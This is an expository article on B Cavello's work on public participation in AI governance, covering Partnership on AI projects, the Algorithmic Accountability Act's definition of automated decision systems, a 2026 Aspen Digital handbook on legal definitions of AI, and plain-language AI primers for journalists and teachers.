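# B Cavello's work on public participation in AI governance

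## From the technology industry to the Partnership on AI

B Cavello (they/them) is director of emerging technologies at Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, a US nonprofit. They previously worked for a card game company, IBM, a nonprofit that studies the effects of artificial intelligence (AI), and a US senator. Their biography on the Aspen Institute's *B Cavello* page describes their aim as "empowering everyone to participate in technological and social governance", and their earlier biographies use nearly the same words. "Everyone" includes people who neither build a technology nor hold public office.

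Public participation means involving people outside companies and government in decisions about a technology, but the term covers arrangements that give those people very different amounts of power. For example, a city that wants to buy face-matching cameras for its police can inform residents by publishing what the cameras do and where they will hang. It can consult residents by holding hearings and reading submissions, and still buy the cameras over their objections. Or it can share the decision by giving a residents' panel a binding vote on the purchase. Organisers call all of these participation, so it helps to ask of any project what would have happened if the participants had said no.

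In a multistakeholder organisation, companies, researchers and civil society groups work together on shared questions. Its members are usually organisations, so a call centre worker, or someone whose photograph is in a police database, takes part only if a member group speaks for them or the staff seek their views.

Cavello studied economics at the University of Texas at Dallas and worked on products before moving into policy. They co-led Phenomenon Media, an arts and education nonprofit that developed a tool for teaching code without computers, and then directed product development and community at Exploding Kittens, a card game start-up that broke crowdfunding records. By 2017 they were senior engagement lead in IBM's Watson AI division. TechCongress' *b Cavello*, a profile from the program that later placed them in the Senate, describes the job as talking with world leaders about putting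 AI to use.

In spring 2019 Cavello joined Assembly, a fellowship on the ethics and governance of AI run by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2019 Assembly Cohort* (2019) names seventeen fellows and describes the format: two weeks of learning and team-building, then twelve weeks of building projects in teams. Cavello's own site, *ANALYTICAL CREATIVE*, lists "Surveillance State of the Union" as their Assembly talk. The project team used government contracts, co-authored papers and public releases to start mapping who does surveillance research with whom. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What We Created During Assembly 2019* (2019), the map showed overlap between the universities collaborating on surveillance research funded by the US government and those involved in similar work by Chinese firms implicated in the suppression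 of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The team wanted researchers to see that work they considered theoretical had consequences for people under state surveillance. That summer the team had an unfinished data visualisation, its code, and a plan for short illustrative cases.

Cavello was already a program lead at the Partnership on AI by then, and stayed until about 2021. "Serving as a Congressional Innovation Fellow" appeared in Cavello's *Posts* in April 2021. As a fellow, they worked in Senator Ron Wyden's office, advising on privacy and algorithmic accountability, and then moved to Aspen Digital. They also sit on the board of Metagov, a research nonprofit that promotes digital self-governance, and in 2025 they were assistant program chair of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main AI research conferences.

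### How the Partnership worked

The Partnership on AI was founded in 2016. Its founding members include Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and it grew to more than 100 partner organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, UNICEF and The New York Times. The MacArthur Foundation's article *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* reports that the foundation has given the Partnership $2.6 million since 2017 for general operations and events. In the same article, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who helped found the Partnership, recalls wanting "a deep sense of a democratic process", with a balance between industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society.

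The Partnership did much of its early work through working groups. Terah Lyons, then executive director, called them its main bodies for examining good practice. The first groups covered the effects of automation on labour; fairness, accountability and transparency; and AI in safety-critical settings. Members did the research and drafting, while staff oversaw the choice of projects, managed them and sometimes provided money or research help.

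That arrangement makes Cavello's own contribution hard to identify, since people who manage a group are seldom credited as authors. Their biographies credit them with leading research in areas such as fairness, transparency and AI's impact on labour, though the TechCongress profile mentions only labour and the economy. The Partnership's publications in those areas list other people or no one. *ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019) launched the Partnership's project to standardise how developers document machine learning systems. The acknowledgements in the two main labour publications list other people, and the paper on facial recognition has no named authors.

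*Better Metrics, Shared Prosperity* (Cavello, Klinova and Stray, 2020), a talk given on 20 June 2020, is the clearest evidence of Cavello's part in the Partnership's work. It presented two strands of that work. One was a research agenda on designing AI to widen workers' economic opportunities, a subject the speakers considered largely missing from research on responsible AI. The other, "What Are You Optimizing For?", concerned the metrics that automated systems and their developers try to increase, and how to make those metrics reflect human outcomes such as well-being. Cavello also gave a talk on labour, *Beyond the Future of Work*, for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit. Cavello thus helped run this research and presented it in public, but there is too little evidence to credit them with any particular finding in the three projects below, which are the most substantial in the areas they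 are said to have led.

### Labour, faces and well-being

The labour case studies addressed whether a company's productivity gains from AI come at the expense of jobs, a question on which economists had disagreed. A working group picked three firms from more than 100 candidates: Tata Steel Europe in the Netherlands, Axis Bank in India, and Zymergen, a Californian biotech start-up. Researchers interviewed 25 people over six months in late 2018 and early 2019, mostly before the first record of Cavello at the Partnership.

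All three firms reported gains. Tata Steel credited its AI-related projects with raising earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation by roughly 13 percent, with the same production staffing. Zymergen reported ten times the experimental throughput of a conventional laboratory. Axis Bank handled growing numbers of customer queries with fewer agents, partly because of a chatbot. The Partnership on AI's *AI, Labor, and Economy Case Study Compendium Synthesis* warns that these are the companies' own figures and that other process changes always accompanied the AI. Its opening summary mentions "no reported layoffs to date", but a later passage describes a direct workforce reduction at Axis Bank. That reduction affected customer service staff employed by an outside contractor, so a count of the bank's own employees would not include it.

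The bigger weakness is that the researchers interviewed executives, managers, data scientists and other people close to the decision to adopt AI, but no steel plant operators, call centre agents or laboratory technicians. The synthesis acknowledges this, and also that firms with good experiences were probably keener to take part. It mostly advises managers to explain a new system to workers early, make its workings intelligible, and use what existing employees know. That advice is sensible, but it comes from a study of workers that did not consult those most affected. The Partnership on AI's *What are AI's Real-World Impacts on Labor and the Economy?* identifies interviews with them as a task for future research.

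The Partnership consulted more widely for its work on facial recognition. Between September 2019 and January 2020 it held workshops with partner organisations and with communities that develop, use or live with these systems, though most participants brought US and Western European perspectives. It aimed to give policymakers a common vocabulary. The Partnership on AI's *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) explains that the software first checks whether an image contains a face, then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. It compares this with stored templates of known people. Verification compares the face with one stored person, as when an entry system checks an employee's face, while identification searches through many. Each comparison produces a match score, typically between 0 and 1, and the system reports a possible match when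 the score passes a threshold.

People choose that threshold, and it harms some people whether it is low or high. A low threshold makes the system point to the wrong person more often, while a high one makes it miss people it should have recognised, such as a traveller whose passport photograph fails to match. The score does not measure certainty. Even a perfect 1 does not establish that two pictures show the same person, and the same score may mean different things in Microsoft's and Amazon's systems.

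According to the paper, developers and users set the threshold. Its glossary defines "user" to exclude the individuals and communities on whom someone else uses the system. This accurately describes the industry, and it shows how little say the people in front of the camera have over a setting that can get them stopped by the police.

The paper gives policymakers questions to ask and leaves policy recommendations out of scope. In reactions printed in the Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) alongside the launch, human rights groups were friendly but wanted more. Access Now, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer definitions and called for "red lines" where nobody may develop or deploy the technology. Amnesty International treated shared terms as a first step towards regulation.

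The third project did produce recommendations. It was a framework for protecting workers' well-being when employers introduce AI, and Hickok (2020) announced it that August in *Introducing a Framework for Promoting Workforce Well-being in an AI-Integrated Workplace*. An expert group drew on existing research and took comments from academics, companies, labour unions and civil society at a 2019 workshop held with the Ford Foundation. In its *Framework for Promoting Workforce Well-being in the AI-Integrated Workplace*, the Partnership treats human rights as the base for everything else, and adds physical, financial, intellectual and emotional well-being, and a sense of purpose. It gives employers recommendations, considerations, discussion questions mainly for decision makers, and a survey for their workers.

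Unions had a voice here that they lacked in the case studies, and the framework refers to negotiating competing interests and to bottom-up engagement. But a survey is only consultation, because an employer can adopt the whole framework, read every answer and still install the system as planned.

### Who pays and who steers

The main criticism of the Partnership is that companies help to fund and steer the body that advises them, and there are plenty of reasons for concern. The Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team* page lists, above the staff and apparently as the board, people from Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, DeepMind and IBM, and from the ACLU, Ohio State University and the MacArthur Foundation. The consultancy McKinsey & Company co-wrote the labour case studies, and one of its people co-chaired the working group. McKinsey was also an investor in Zymergen, one of the three firms studied. To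 its credit, the synthesis discloses the investment, but disclosure does not make the choice of Zymergen more independent.

Facial recognition is the more revealing case. Microsoft and Amazon, both founding members, had their own systems. The ACLU, also a partner, signed a 2019 coalition letter asking for a federal moratorium. An organisation that included all three could agree on what a match threshold is much more easily than on whether the police should have the technology. The paper doesn't explain why it leaves out recommendations, so attributing the omission to this disagreement is an inference, though a plausible one.

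The Partnership usually replies that it is independent and that partners "collectively contribute but never individually dictate". This rules out one company giving orders, but several large companies can want the same thing without any of them dictating it, and their influence may show mainly in the subjects that never come up.

Access is a better defence of corporate membership. The case study researchers found their firms through existing relationships, which, according to the synthesis, brought trust and candour. Civil society groups also benefited from the meetings. Anna Bacciarelli of Amnesty said they had been critical in furthering Amnesty's own analysis of facial recognition. A body with no corporate members would have been freer to recommend a ban, but it would probably have found it harder to get ten people at a steel company to talk. The trade-off for that access is that none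 of the three publications obliges a member company to do anything.

The labour work has since become more demanding. Three days after the June 2020 talk, Klinova (2020) launched the AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative in *What’s the responsibility of the AI industry…*. Under her leadership, the Partnership on AI later asked the industry for "shared prosperity targets", verifiable commitments on good jobs modelled on carbon neutrality targets. More recent case studies also partly fill the gap in the first set, although they still rely on representatives. For the Partnership on AI's *Seeking Worker Input in the Use of AI*, researchers interviewed representatives of two employers and of three unions that had bargained for and won job protections relating to AI, covering about 30,000 people in Ireland, Italy and the United States.

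Others produced the Partnership's guidance specifically on participation. Tina Park led the work with a task force that the Partnership convened in 2023, two years after Cavello moved to Congress. Park writes in *Guidance for Inclusive AI* that the organisers chose members who work closely with affected communities, but concedes that all of them work professionally in AI and digital technology.

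## Defining AI in law: the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the 2026 handbook

A law can require a company to do what the Partnership on AI could only recommend. In *Meet the Fellows 2021*, Cavello (2021) recalls that conversations at the Partnership ended with "it's up to policymakers" so often that it almost became a joke. Cavello had worried for years about how little lawmakers knew about technology. A notorious 2006 description of the internet as a "series of tubes" helped inspire their education nonprofit.

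In Senator Wyden's office, Cavello worked on privacy, algorithmic accountability, and labour and disability rights. According to their Aspen Institute biography, they also worked on internet governance and still mentor incoming congressional fellows. In January 2026 they briefed the new fellows on algorithmic accountability, which TechCongress (2026) lists among the legislative efforts that former fellows "supported".

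Wyden and his co-sponsors introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 that February as a rewrite of a 2019 bill. The sponsors first spoke with dozens of experts and advocacy groups, according to a press release that WisPolitics published as *U.S. Sen. Baldwin co-sponsors Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022). Cavello advised Wyden on the subject, but neither TechCongress nor Cavello's own analysis of the bill credits them with any particular clause.

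That analysis is a chapter of *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), an Aspen Digital handbook on legal definitions of AI that Cavello edited with Nicholas P. Garcia and Eleanor Tursman. In the introduction, Garcia promises "independent expert analysis". Cavello is an expert on this bill but not independent of it, because they used to advise its lead sponsor. Their suggested further reading includes their own post "Why I'm (Still) Hyped About the Algorithmic Accountability Act". The chapter is most useful for explaining why the bill is worded as it is.

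### From the 2019 text to the 2022 text

All versions of the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, require large companies to study how automated systems affect people. Ben Winters, who wrote the handbook's chapter on the 2019 bill, traces that bill to stories such as Amazon's admission that an algorithm it built led to discriminatory outcomes. Critics called this first version vague, and some saw it as a "messaging bill", one that politicians introduce to make a point.

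The 2019 text defined an automated decision system as a "computational process" that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" and affects consumers. The 2022 text widened this to "any system, software, or process" that uses computation and whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". According to Cavello, the longer list arguably means the same as "computational process" but gives lawyers less room to quibble over what counts as a process. The drafters dropped the reference to consumers because other parts of the bill already included it.

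Cavello objects to "makes a decision" because it describes software as if it were a person. In the new wording, software produces results and people use them. Winters makes the more practical objection that, with the old phrase, companies could escape the 2019 bill by describing their procedures as less automated than they were. The 2022 wording makes this harder because a company has to show that the decision was not based on the result at all.

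The biggest change was a new term, "augmented critical decision process", for a whole procedure that uses an automated decision system to make a critical decision. Cavello argues for the term on the grounds that software can do harm without being faulty. If an employer automates a bad hiring rule, testing only the software might show that it applies the rule perfectly. The employer can still apply that rule to ten thousand applicants in an afternoon, and the applicants may never learn who was responsible.

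Cavello adds that the term was also meant to cover early uses of generative AI, which researchers knew about before ChatGPT. The definition of an automated decision system mentions machine learning and statistics only as examples, so it doesn't depend on any one technique. Tursman's timeline in the handbook points to an advantage of this approach. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers revised definitions that described what AI can do, but the Act's definition needed no update.

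The drafters also excluded passive computing infrastructure, meaning intermediary technology, such as networking or data storage, that doesn't influence or determine the outcome of a decision. Cavello describes this as an extra precaution, or perhaps a concession to critics who thought the definition covered everything.

### A landlord, a spreadsheet and a web host

A hypothetical company rents out apartments in several states and takes in $80 million a year. Its staff type each applicant's income, credit score and past evictions into a spreadsheet. A formula turns these into points, and the manager rejects anyone with fewer than 60.

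The spreadsheet is an automated decision system because it computes a score that the manager relies on, even though the formula involves no machine learning. Housing is on the bill's list of critical decisions, along with education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, healthcare and legal services. So the augmented critical decision process is the entire screening procedure, including what the staff enter, the cut-off of 60 and any exceptions the manager makes.

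Whether the landlord has any duties then depends on its size. Under the 2022 text, a company that uses such a process is a "covered entity" if it meets any of these conditions:

- It averaged more than $50 million in annual gross receipts over three years.
- It has more than $250 million in equity value.
- It uses identifying information about more than a million consumers, households or devices to develop or run these systems.

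The landlord meets the first condition. An independent family firm with $4 million in receipts and a few hundred tenants could use an identical spreadsheet and have no obligations under the bill. Cavello defends such limits by arguing that the bill responds to the speed and scale of automation.

The bill places no duties on the web host for storing the landlord's file, however big the host is, because storage doesn't influence who gets an apartment. If the host also sells a tool that scores tenants, it supplies an automated decision system and faces the lower threshold for suppliers, $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value. The bill covers a supplier above that threshold if it built the tool for companies as large as the landlord to use in critical decisions, or reasonably expects them to use it that way.

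The bill also applies only to companies under the FTC's jurisdiction. Banks are outside it, so a bank could use the same formula on mortgage applicants without being covered, even though lending is a critical decision.

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* (2022), from Senator Baldwin's office, sets out what the landlord would have to do. The landlord would have to describe the procedure that the spreadsheet replaced, document the data, test the system's performance before and after introducing it, and evaluate how far applicants can contest or appeal a rejection. It would also have to try to eliminate or reduce any likely serious harm, and keep its records for five years after it stopped using the system. If it couldn't complete part of the assessment, it would have to record which part and why. The FTC would receive a summary and list key details in a public registry.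 Both the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce these duties.

The landlord would also have to "meaningfully consult" people inside and outside the company, "to the extent possible". A tenants' association might therefore get a hearing, which the Partnership's voluntary guidance could not guarantee. But the landlord could keep the spreadsheet over the association's objections, provided it had done the assessment and tried to deal with the harms. The registry might matter more to a rejected applicant, who may not know now that a score exists.

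### The spreadsheet objection

Critics often complain that a legal definition of AI "would cover a spreadsheet." The complaint is accurate in this case, and Cavello accepts it. Drawing on research by the law professor Rashida Richardson, Cavello replies that spreadsheets are very consequential when people use them to make consequential decisions. An applicant rejected by a spreadsheet formula is no better off because the formula is simple. A law that covered only machine learning would also give a landlord a reason to keep using cruder software.

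The size thresholds and the list of critical decisions exclude most people who use spreadsheets, which is a good answer to the charge that the bill would regulate all of them. The answer is weaker for the companies that remain. A large employer may have hundreds of spreadsheets that bear on pay or promotion, and it would need to find them and judge whether each result served as "a basis" for a decision. The maker of the spreadsheet program has a problem too, since it can reasonably expect some large landlord to use its product to screen tenants. It could argue that a blank spreadsheet computes nothing until the customer writes a formula, but the FTC or a court would have to settle the point.

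California chose a narrower rule, which Richardson analyses in her own chapter. The state's privacy agency finalised regulations in September 2025 that apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They exclude spreadsheets by name, unless the spreadsheet replaces human decision-making. California's rule doesn't apply if the landlord's manager understands the score, looks at the other information and has the authority to overrule the score. The 2022 bill would still apply, because the score remains a basis for the decision. California's version spares companies a lot of paperwork, but it also gives them the incentive that worried Winters, which is to add a person at the end of the procedure and describe the procedure as human.

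The complaint about compliance costs has come mainly from industry. BSA (2023), a software industry group, called impact assessments "the right overall approach" for high-risk AI but doubted that a later version of the bill would be workable in practice. Academic reviewers were more favorable. In *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence*, Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2024) called the bill pragmatic, with room for improvement.

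Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation raised more basic objections to the 2019 bill in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (New, 2019). New objected that the bill held algorithms to different standards than humans, and that it targeted only large firms when small ones could do equal harm. The 2022 revision partly answers the first objection by assessing the whole procedure, including human steps, but it still doesn't cover a landlord who rejects applicants on a hunch, with no computation. The second objection stands. A company's size is a reasonable measure of how many people it can harm, but a bill limited to large firms doesn't help someone whom a small landlord has wrongly turned away.

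Critics also disliked that the bill wouldn't pre-empt, or override, state laws on the same subject. It expressly leaves state, tribal and local laws in place, so the landlord might have to satisfy several sets of rules. Supporters of tougher state laws would see that as a merit. Another complaint was that the bill left too much to the FTC, which would write the detailed requirements and could add further kinds of critical decision. Cavello mentions all these criticisms in one sentence and doesn't dispute them.

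### What counts as a decision

Cavello acknowledges a weakness in the drafting. The bill uses the word "decision" throughout but never defines it. The word could mean an outcome that affects someone or a mental act, and a company facing a large penalty would have a strong incentive to argue for the second meaning.

The difference matters for AI agents, which are systems that act for a user, often in many steps. Suppose the landlord replaces its spreadsheet with an agent that answers enquiries and books viewings, and the agent never replies to some applicants. Those applicants have lost their chance at an apartment, but the landlord can say that nobody made a decision if a decision has to happen in a person's mind.

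Cavello thinks the bill tends to focus on outcomes, because it describes critical decisions by their legal or material effects. They also point to examples in the original press material that suggest an intention to cover such systems. Press material carries little weight in court, because judges start from the text. The 2022 rewrite may even have made the problem worse. The 2019 phrase "makes a decision" fitted a system that acts alone fairly well. The new text requires a result that serves as a basis for some decision, and when an agent acts, there may be no later decision. Cavello concedes that the language may need revisiting.

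### The bill since 2022

No version of the bill has become law. The sponsors tried again in September 2023 with the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023), which Cavello's chapter does not mention. In its *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 Summary* (2023), Senator Wyden's office presented the bill as a targeted measure, in contrast to proposals for new agencies or "burdensome licensing regimes".

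Wyden introduced the current version, S.2164, on 25 June 2025 with seven Democratic co-sponsors. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee that day. Yvette Clarke introduced a companion bill in the House that September, and LegiScan lists 31 sponsors, all Democrats. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that has backed the bill since 2019, endorsed it again. The 2025 text, as copied on Congress.wiki, keeps the augmented critical decision process and the section ruling out pre-emption. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

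The definition has spread more widely than the bill itself. Cavello lists the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and two 2023 Senate bills among the documents that refer to the 2022 wording. Winters finds that the 2019 wording influenced bills in Washington, Connecticut and California.

According to Tursman's timeline, the 2025 proposal for a moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress removed from a budget bill, also used the Act's approach to defining AI. The two measures had very different aims, so a broad definition that extends protection to more people in Wyden's bill would have blocked more state laws under the moratorium.

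### Four families of definition

The handbook is for people who draft and interpret laws, and its editors don't recommend a single definition. In interviews, legislative staff told them that drafters often copy definitions from one law to another without knowing the assumptions behind them. So the handbook groups definitions by the earlier definitions they derive from. Garcia wrote the introduction and closing essay, and different authors wrote the chapters.

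| Family and first text | What the definition turns on | Chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence: US defence authorisation act, 2018 | Five alternative descriptions, including systems that learn from data | Mark Dalton |
| AI system: Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 2019 | Capability and autonomy | Christine Custis; Nathan C. Walker on a 2020 US law; Margaret Mitchell on the OECD's update; Rumman Chowdhury on Colorado's AI Act |
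| Automated decision system: Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2019 | The system's effect on decisions | Ben Winters; B Cavello on the 2022 bill; Rashida Richardson on California's privacy rules |
| General-purpose AI: EU AI Act | Range of possible uses | Anna Lenhart; Stan Adams on EU guidelines; Ranjit Singh on President Biden's 2023 executive order; Miranda Bogen on California's SB-53 |

The landlord's spreadsheet clearly falls within the third family. It probably falls outside the others, because a fixed formula isn't general-purpose and doesn't learn from data or infer how to produce its output. A drafter who copied the 2018 defence definition into a tenant protection bill could therefore unintentionally leave these tenants out.

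Drafters also combine these approaches. As Chowdhury explains, Colorado's law defines an AI system broadly, in the OECD style, then applies its main duties to systems used for consequential decisions about matters such as jobs and housing.

In the closing essay, Garcia argues for sometimes leaving AI undefined. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception are older than AI, and a law can prohibit them whatever tools people use. Laws written around one technology also become outdated. Early US telecommunications law, for example, was written for voice calls over dedicated circuits, and regulators later struggled to classify data networks. Garcia also observes that companion terms such as "high-risk system" often determine what AI laws cover, which suggests that some laws may need only those terms.

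Housing shows both the appeal and the limits of regulating without a definition of AI. US fair housing law already forbids landlords to discriminate by race, whatever method they use, so it doesn't need to define AI. But applicants have to suspect discrimination before they can complain, and Wyden's bill largely aims to find out where automated systems are in use. If the bill didn't mention computation, Congress would have to require large companies to assess every important decision they make, which would be a far heavier burden. Cavello's approach is a compromise that pairs a very loose technical definition with companion terms that limit its scope.

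### Whether agencies can still write definitions

Garcia's introduction gives a legal reason for the handbook's urgency. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Garcia argues that policymakers must now get definitions right in the legislation itself because "they can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies".

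That overstates the ruling. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion recognises that Congress may expressly let an agency define a particular term. One of its examples is a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it by regulation. A court still has to decide where the delegated power ends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it. When Congress leaves a term unclear and doesn't say who should define it, courts no longer defer to the agency's interpretation.

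The 2022 bill expressly allows the FTC to add other kinds of critical decision by regulation if they have similarly significant effects on people's lives, and *Loper Bright* leaves room for that. For the meaning of "decision", however, the bill gives the FTC only a general power to make rules, so a court would be much more likely to define that word itself. Garcia's advice to draft carefully is still sound, but if Congress doesn't want to fix a definition of AI in statute, it can tell an agency to write one.

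### The March 2026 panel

Aspen Digital took the handbook to Capitol Hill in March 2026 for an event sponsored by Wyden's office. Cavello, Dalton and Bogen debated the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the 2018 defence definition and California's SB-53, and Garcia moderated. Aspen Digital says the audience included representatives of 11 congressional offices and committees, the Library of Congress and its Congressional Research Service. It doesn't report that any bill changed as a result.

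The panel presented competing definitions to people who might use them, and it included Dalton, whose employer, the R Street Institute, was not among the bill's supporters. But the panel and the handbook were both expert advice to legislators. Tenants and job applicants, whom these definitions would protect or leave out, had no formal part in either.

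## Explaining AI to the public, journalists and officials

Cavello and their colleagues made the handbook for people who draft laws, but a tenant rejected because of a landlord's formula also needs a way to describe what happened, as do the reporter and the housing official who hear the complaint. In *AI Futures Worth Building*, Cavello (2025) described their team's work as "cultivating AI-ready publics and public-ready AI". The team's primers, lesson plan and training for officials are meant to prepare people for AI, and its work on public AI and benchmarks is meant to make AI suit the public.

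Cavello listed two projects for 2025 under "AI-ready publics": the handbook, and a training program for technologists in state and local government. Both are mainly for officials. Most of the team's work for journalists, teachers and students dates from 2023 and 2024.

The argument for explaining AI in plain language is that people can't take part in a decision they don't have the words to discuss. Aspen Digital's *Public Interest Technology* offers the organisation's plain definitions to "those left out of emerging tech". At an Aspen Digital webinar in December 2023, Sisi Wei, then editor-in-chief of the investigative technology newsroom The Markup, said that people in a community have often noticed a harm without knowing that a particular technology is involved, and that they can do more about it once they know. Marissa Gerchick of the ACLU, quoted in Aspen Digital's *What the Winners Have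 to Say* (2024), argued that accessible descriptions let more people "contribute to and challenge these systems".

Plain words aren't enough by themselves, though. A tenant who can explain a screening score perfectly still needs a landlord who has to answer.

### What the primers teach

The primers are short guides to AI, first released in 2023. "Journalists asked us for this stuff," Cavello said that August in *Raising the Bar on AI Reporting*, an interview published by Siegel Family Endowment, one of the project's funders. Their colleague Eleanor Tursman credited Cavello with the idea of turning difficult technical subjects into material for different audiences.

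The team began by interviewing reporters who had never written about AI, several of whom said they would turn down such a story because it was too intimidating. It then held two dinners for 13 AI experts and people from 28 publications. Journalists asked for terms to be defined within the sentence, where they could copy the definitions, instead of in a glossary at the end. One of the three primers, *Finding Experts in AI*, lists directories and conferences so that reporters don't all interview "the same five men", as Tursman put it.

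Tursman, Cavello and Tom Latkowski wrote Aspen Digital's introductory guide, *A.I. 101* (2023), for journalists, but now recommend it to anyone who communicates about AI. They define machine learning systems as "essentially pattern recognition tools". Tursman had complained that other guides used "trained" without explaining it. *A.I. 101* explains that developers train a system on a large collection of data, such as news articles, to produce a set of instructions called a model. The model then applies the patterns to new data, for example by predicting the next word in a sentence someone is typing.

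The guide's main warning about machine learning is that patterns in a small or narrow collection of data may not hold elsewhere. If all the training pictures show dogs in homes, the system may fail on dogs in a park. The guide is less careful when it describes "accuracy" as only a measure of how well a system represents its training data, since developers normally measure it on examples they have kept out of training. The warning still holds, because if those examples also show dogs indoors, a high score doesn't indicate how well the system will work in a park.

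In a companion primer, Aspen Digital defines generative AI as technology for creating new content from patterns in existing content. It warns that companies profit when customers overestimate their products, and that developers designed ChatGPT to produce confident-sounding text, not factual statements. It distinguishes generative AI from systems that classify things, such as spam filters, on the grounds that generative AI makes content, not decisions. That distinction is too neat, because a landlord can ask a chatbot to rank applicants, and Cavello's own chapter on the 2022 bill argues that the bill's drafters had early uses of generative AI in mind.

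### Putting people back in the sentence

The team's advice on wording is to describe "people who use specific AI tools or capabilities to do tasks". At the webinar, Latkowski applied this advice to a bad sentence he had written himself, "the AI has learned to predict crimes".

He first replaced "has learned", which describes software as a person, with a description of the software matching crime data with information about land use. Next he replaced "the AI" with the name of the method, risk terrain modeling. "Predict crimes" sounded like marketing, so he changed it to identifying "trends that could be triggering crimes". Finally, he added that researchers at Rutgers University had developed the method. The finished sentence came from an article in The Markup.

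The sentence is much better, but it names only the people who built the tool. *Introducing the 2023 Reporting on AI Hall of Fame* (Gasti, 2024) reprints a longer excerpt that also names the user, the city of Newark, New Jersey, which wanted to find places where aggravated assaults were most likely. Newark residents can vote against a mayor but have no vote at Rutgers, so the sentence about Newark is more useful for public participation.

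Cavello's favourite example is the claim that "an algorithm fired 500 workers". Cavello told Siegel Family Endowment that management fired the workers, and may or may not have used an algorithm to do it. The number varies (it is 3,000 in *A.I. 101*), so the example is an illustration, not a documented case. The distinction matters because workers can bargain with managers, sue them or report them to a regulator, but can't do any of that with an algorithm.

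In the same interview, Cavello blamed many of AI's harms on the use of technology "to speed up and scale up already broken processes", a concern they also raised in their chapter on the 2022 bill. They also wanted people to understand that developers choose what counts as "good" or success, and that AI is already in everyday tools such as spell check and camera autofocus.

Cavello is more relaxed about the term "AI" itself, and told Wei at the webinar that they had been on a mission to have it "stand for nothing", though their communications director disliked the idea. Under this approach, a writer would use "AI" as a loose label, never spell it out as "artificial intelligence", and then describe the particular tool. Wei agreed, comparing the word to Kleenex. For example, The Markup would report that professors use software that flags work as AI-generated, not that an AI accuses students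 of cheating. It would also report that the software often wrongly flags students writing in a second language. Wei admitted that the newsroom sometimes breaks this rule in headlines to attract clicks.

The webinar also launched a competition for good descriptions of AI in 100 words or fewer. According to the rubric in Aspen Digital's *2023 Reporting on AI Hall of Fame*, entries should be accessible, emphasise human actors and stick to what tools can do now. Writers should choose verbs such as "generates" or "processes" over "writes", "believes" or "understands", although personifying words are acceptable in an obvious simile or in quotation marks. Judges picked 15 winners from hundreds of excerpts. In one, a writer for Duke University's medical school put "train" and "learn" in quotation marks. The judges also suggested improvements to winning entries. Aspen Digital praised one by the human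 rights group WITNESS for explaining that AI needs human oversight, but wanted it to specify the type of tool.

The rules help most when a writer is trying to find out who is responsible. They are less neutral about what AI is. *A.I. 101* gives, as an example of accurate description, a sentence saying that large language models "lack the capacity to 'know' what they are doing". That claim is philosophically disputed, so a reporter who copied it would be taking a side.

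Cavello also discussed media and technology literacy, and bringing more diverse voices into conversations about technology, on the Activists of Tech podcast. They recorded the episode, *Hope & imagining a better world with B Cavello*, the day after the 2024 US presidential election. Aspen Digital lists an appearance by the team on "tbh from NPR", which the public radio station KALW makes and describes as by, about and for teenagers. The program includes an episode on AI literacy, but KALW's listing doesn't name Cavello.

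### Teachers and schools

*Interpreting AI in the News*, by Latkowski, Cavello and Tursman, offers high school and junior college teachers a lesson plan that turns the same advice into a reading exercise. Students learn to spot how a writer's choices affect what readers believe about how AI works, what it can do and who is using it. The plan comes with a sample presentation, conversation starters and assessment guidelines, and teachers may adapt it freely. The team consulted high school educators, the AI Education Project and the National Association for Media Literacy Education.

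Before the plan came out, NAMLE's executive director, Michelle Ciulla Lipkin, had joined Cavello in arguing for a change in policy. In *We Can't Wait For Media Literacy Education in the Age of AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, Cavello and Ciulla Lipkin (2024) warn against reducing media literacy to spotting AI fakes. Detection software makes mistakes, and people also deceive each other with "cheapfakes", such as a real photograph with a false label. A student who has learned only to ask whether AI made a picture would accept that photograph. Cavello and Ciulla Lipkin want students to ask who made a message, for whom and why.

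They call for media literacy throughout the curriculum, training for teachers, and state mandates that legislators fund and carry out. Funding is probably the most important of these, because a free lesson plan only helps teachers who already have the time and permission to use it. Gerstl-Pepin (2026), in *Generative AI, Deepfakes, & Disinformation*, finds it unclear how much schools teach media literacy, even in states with policies on it, or whether the lessons cover generative AI.

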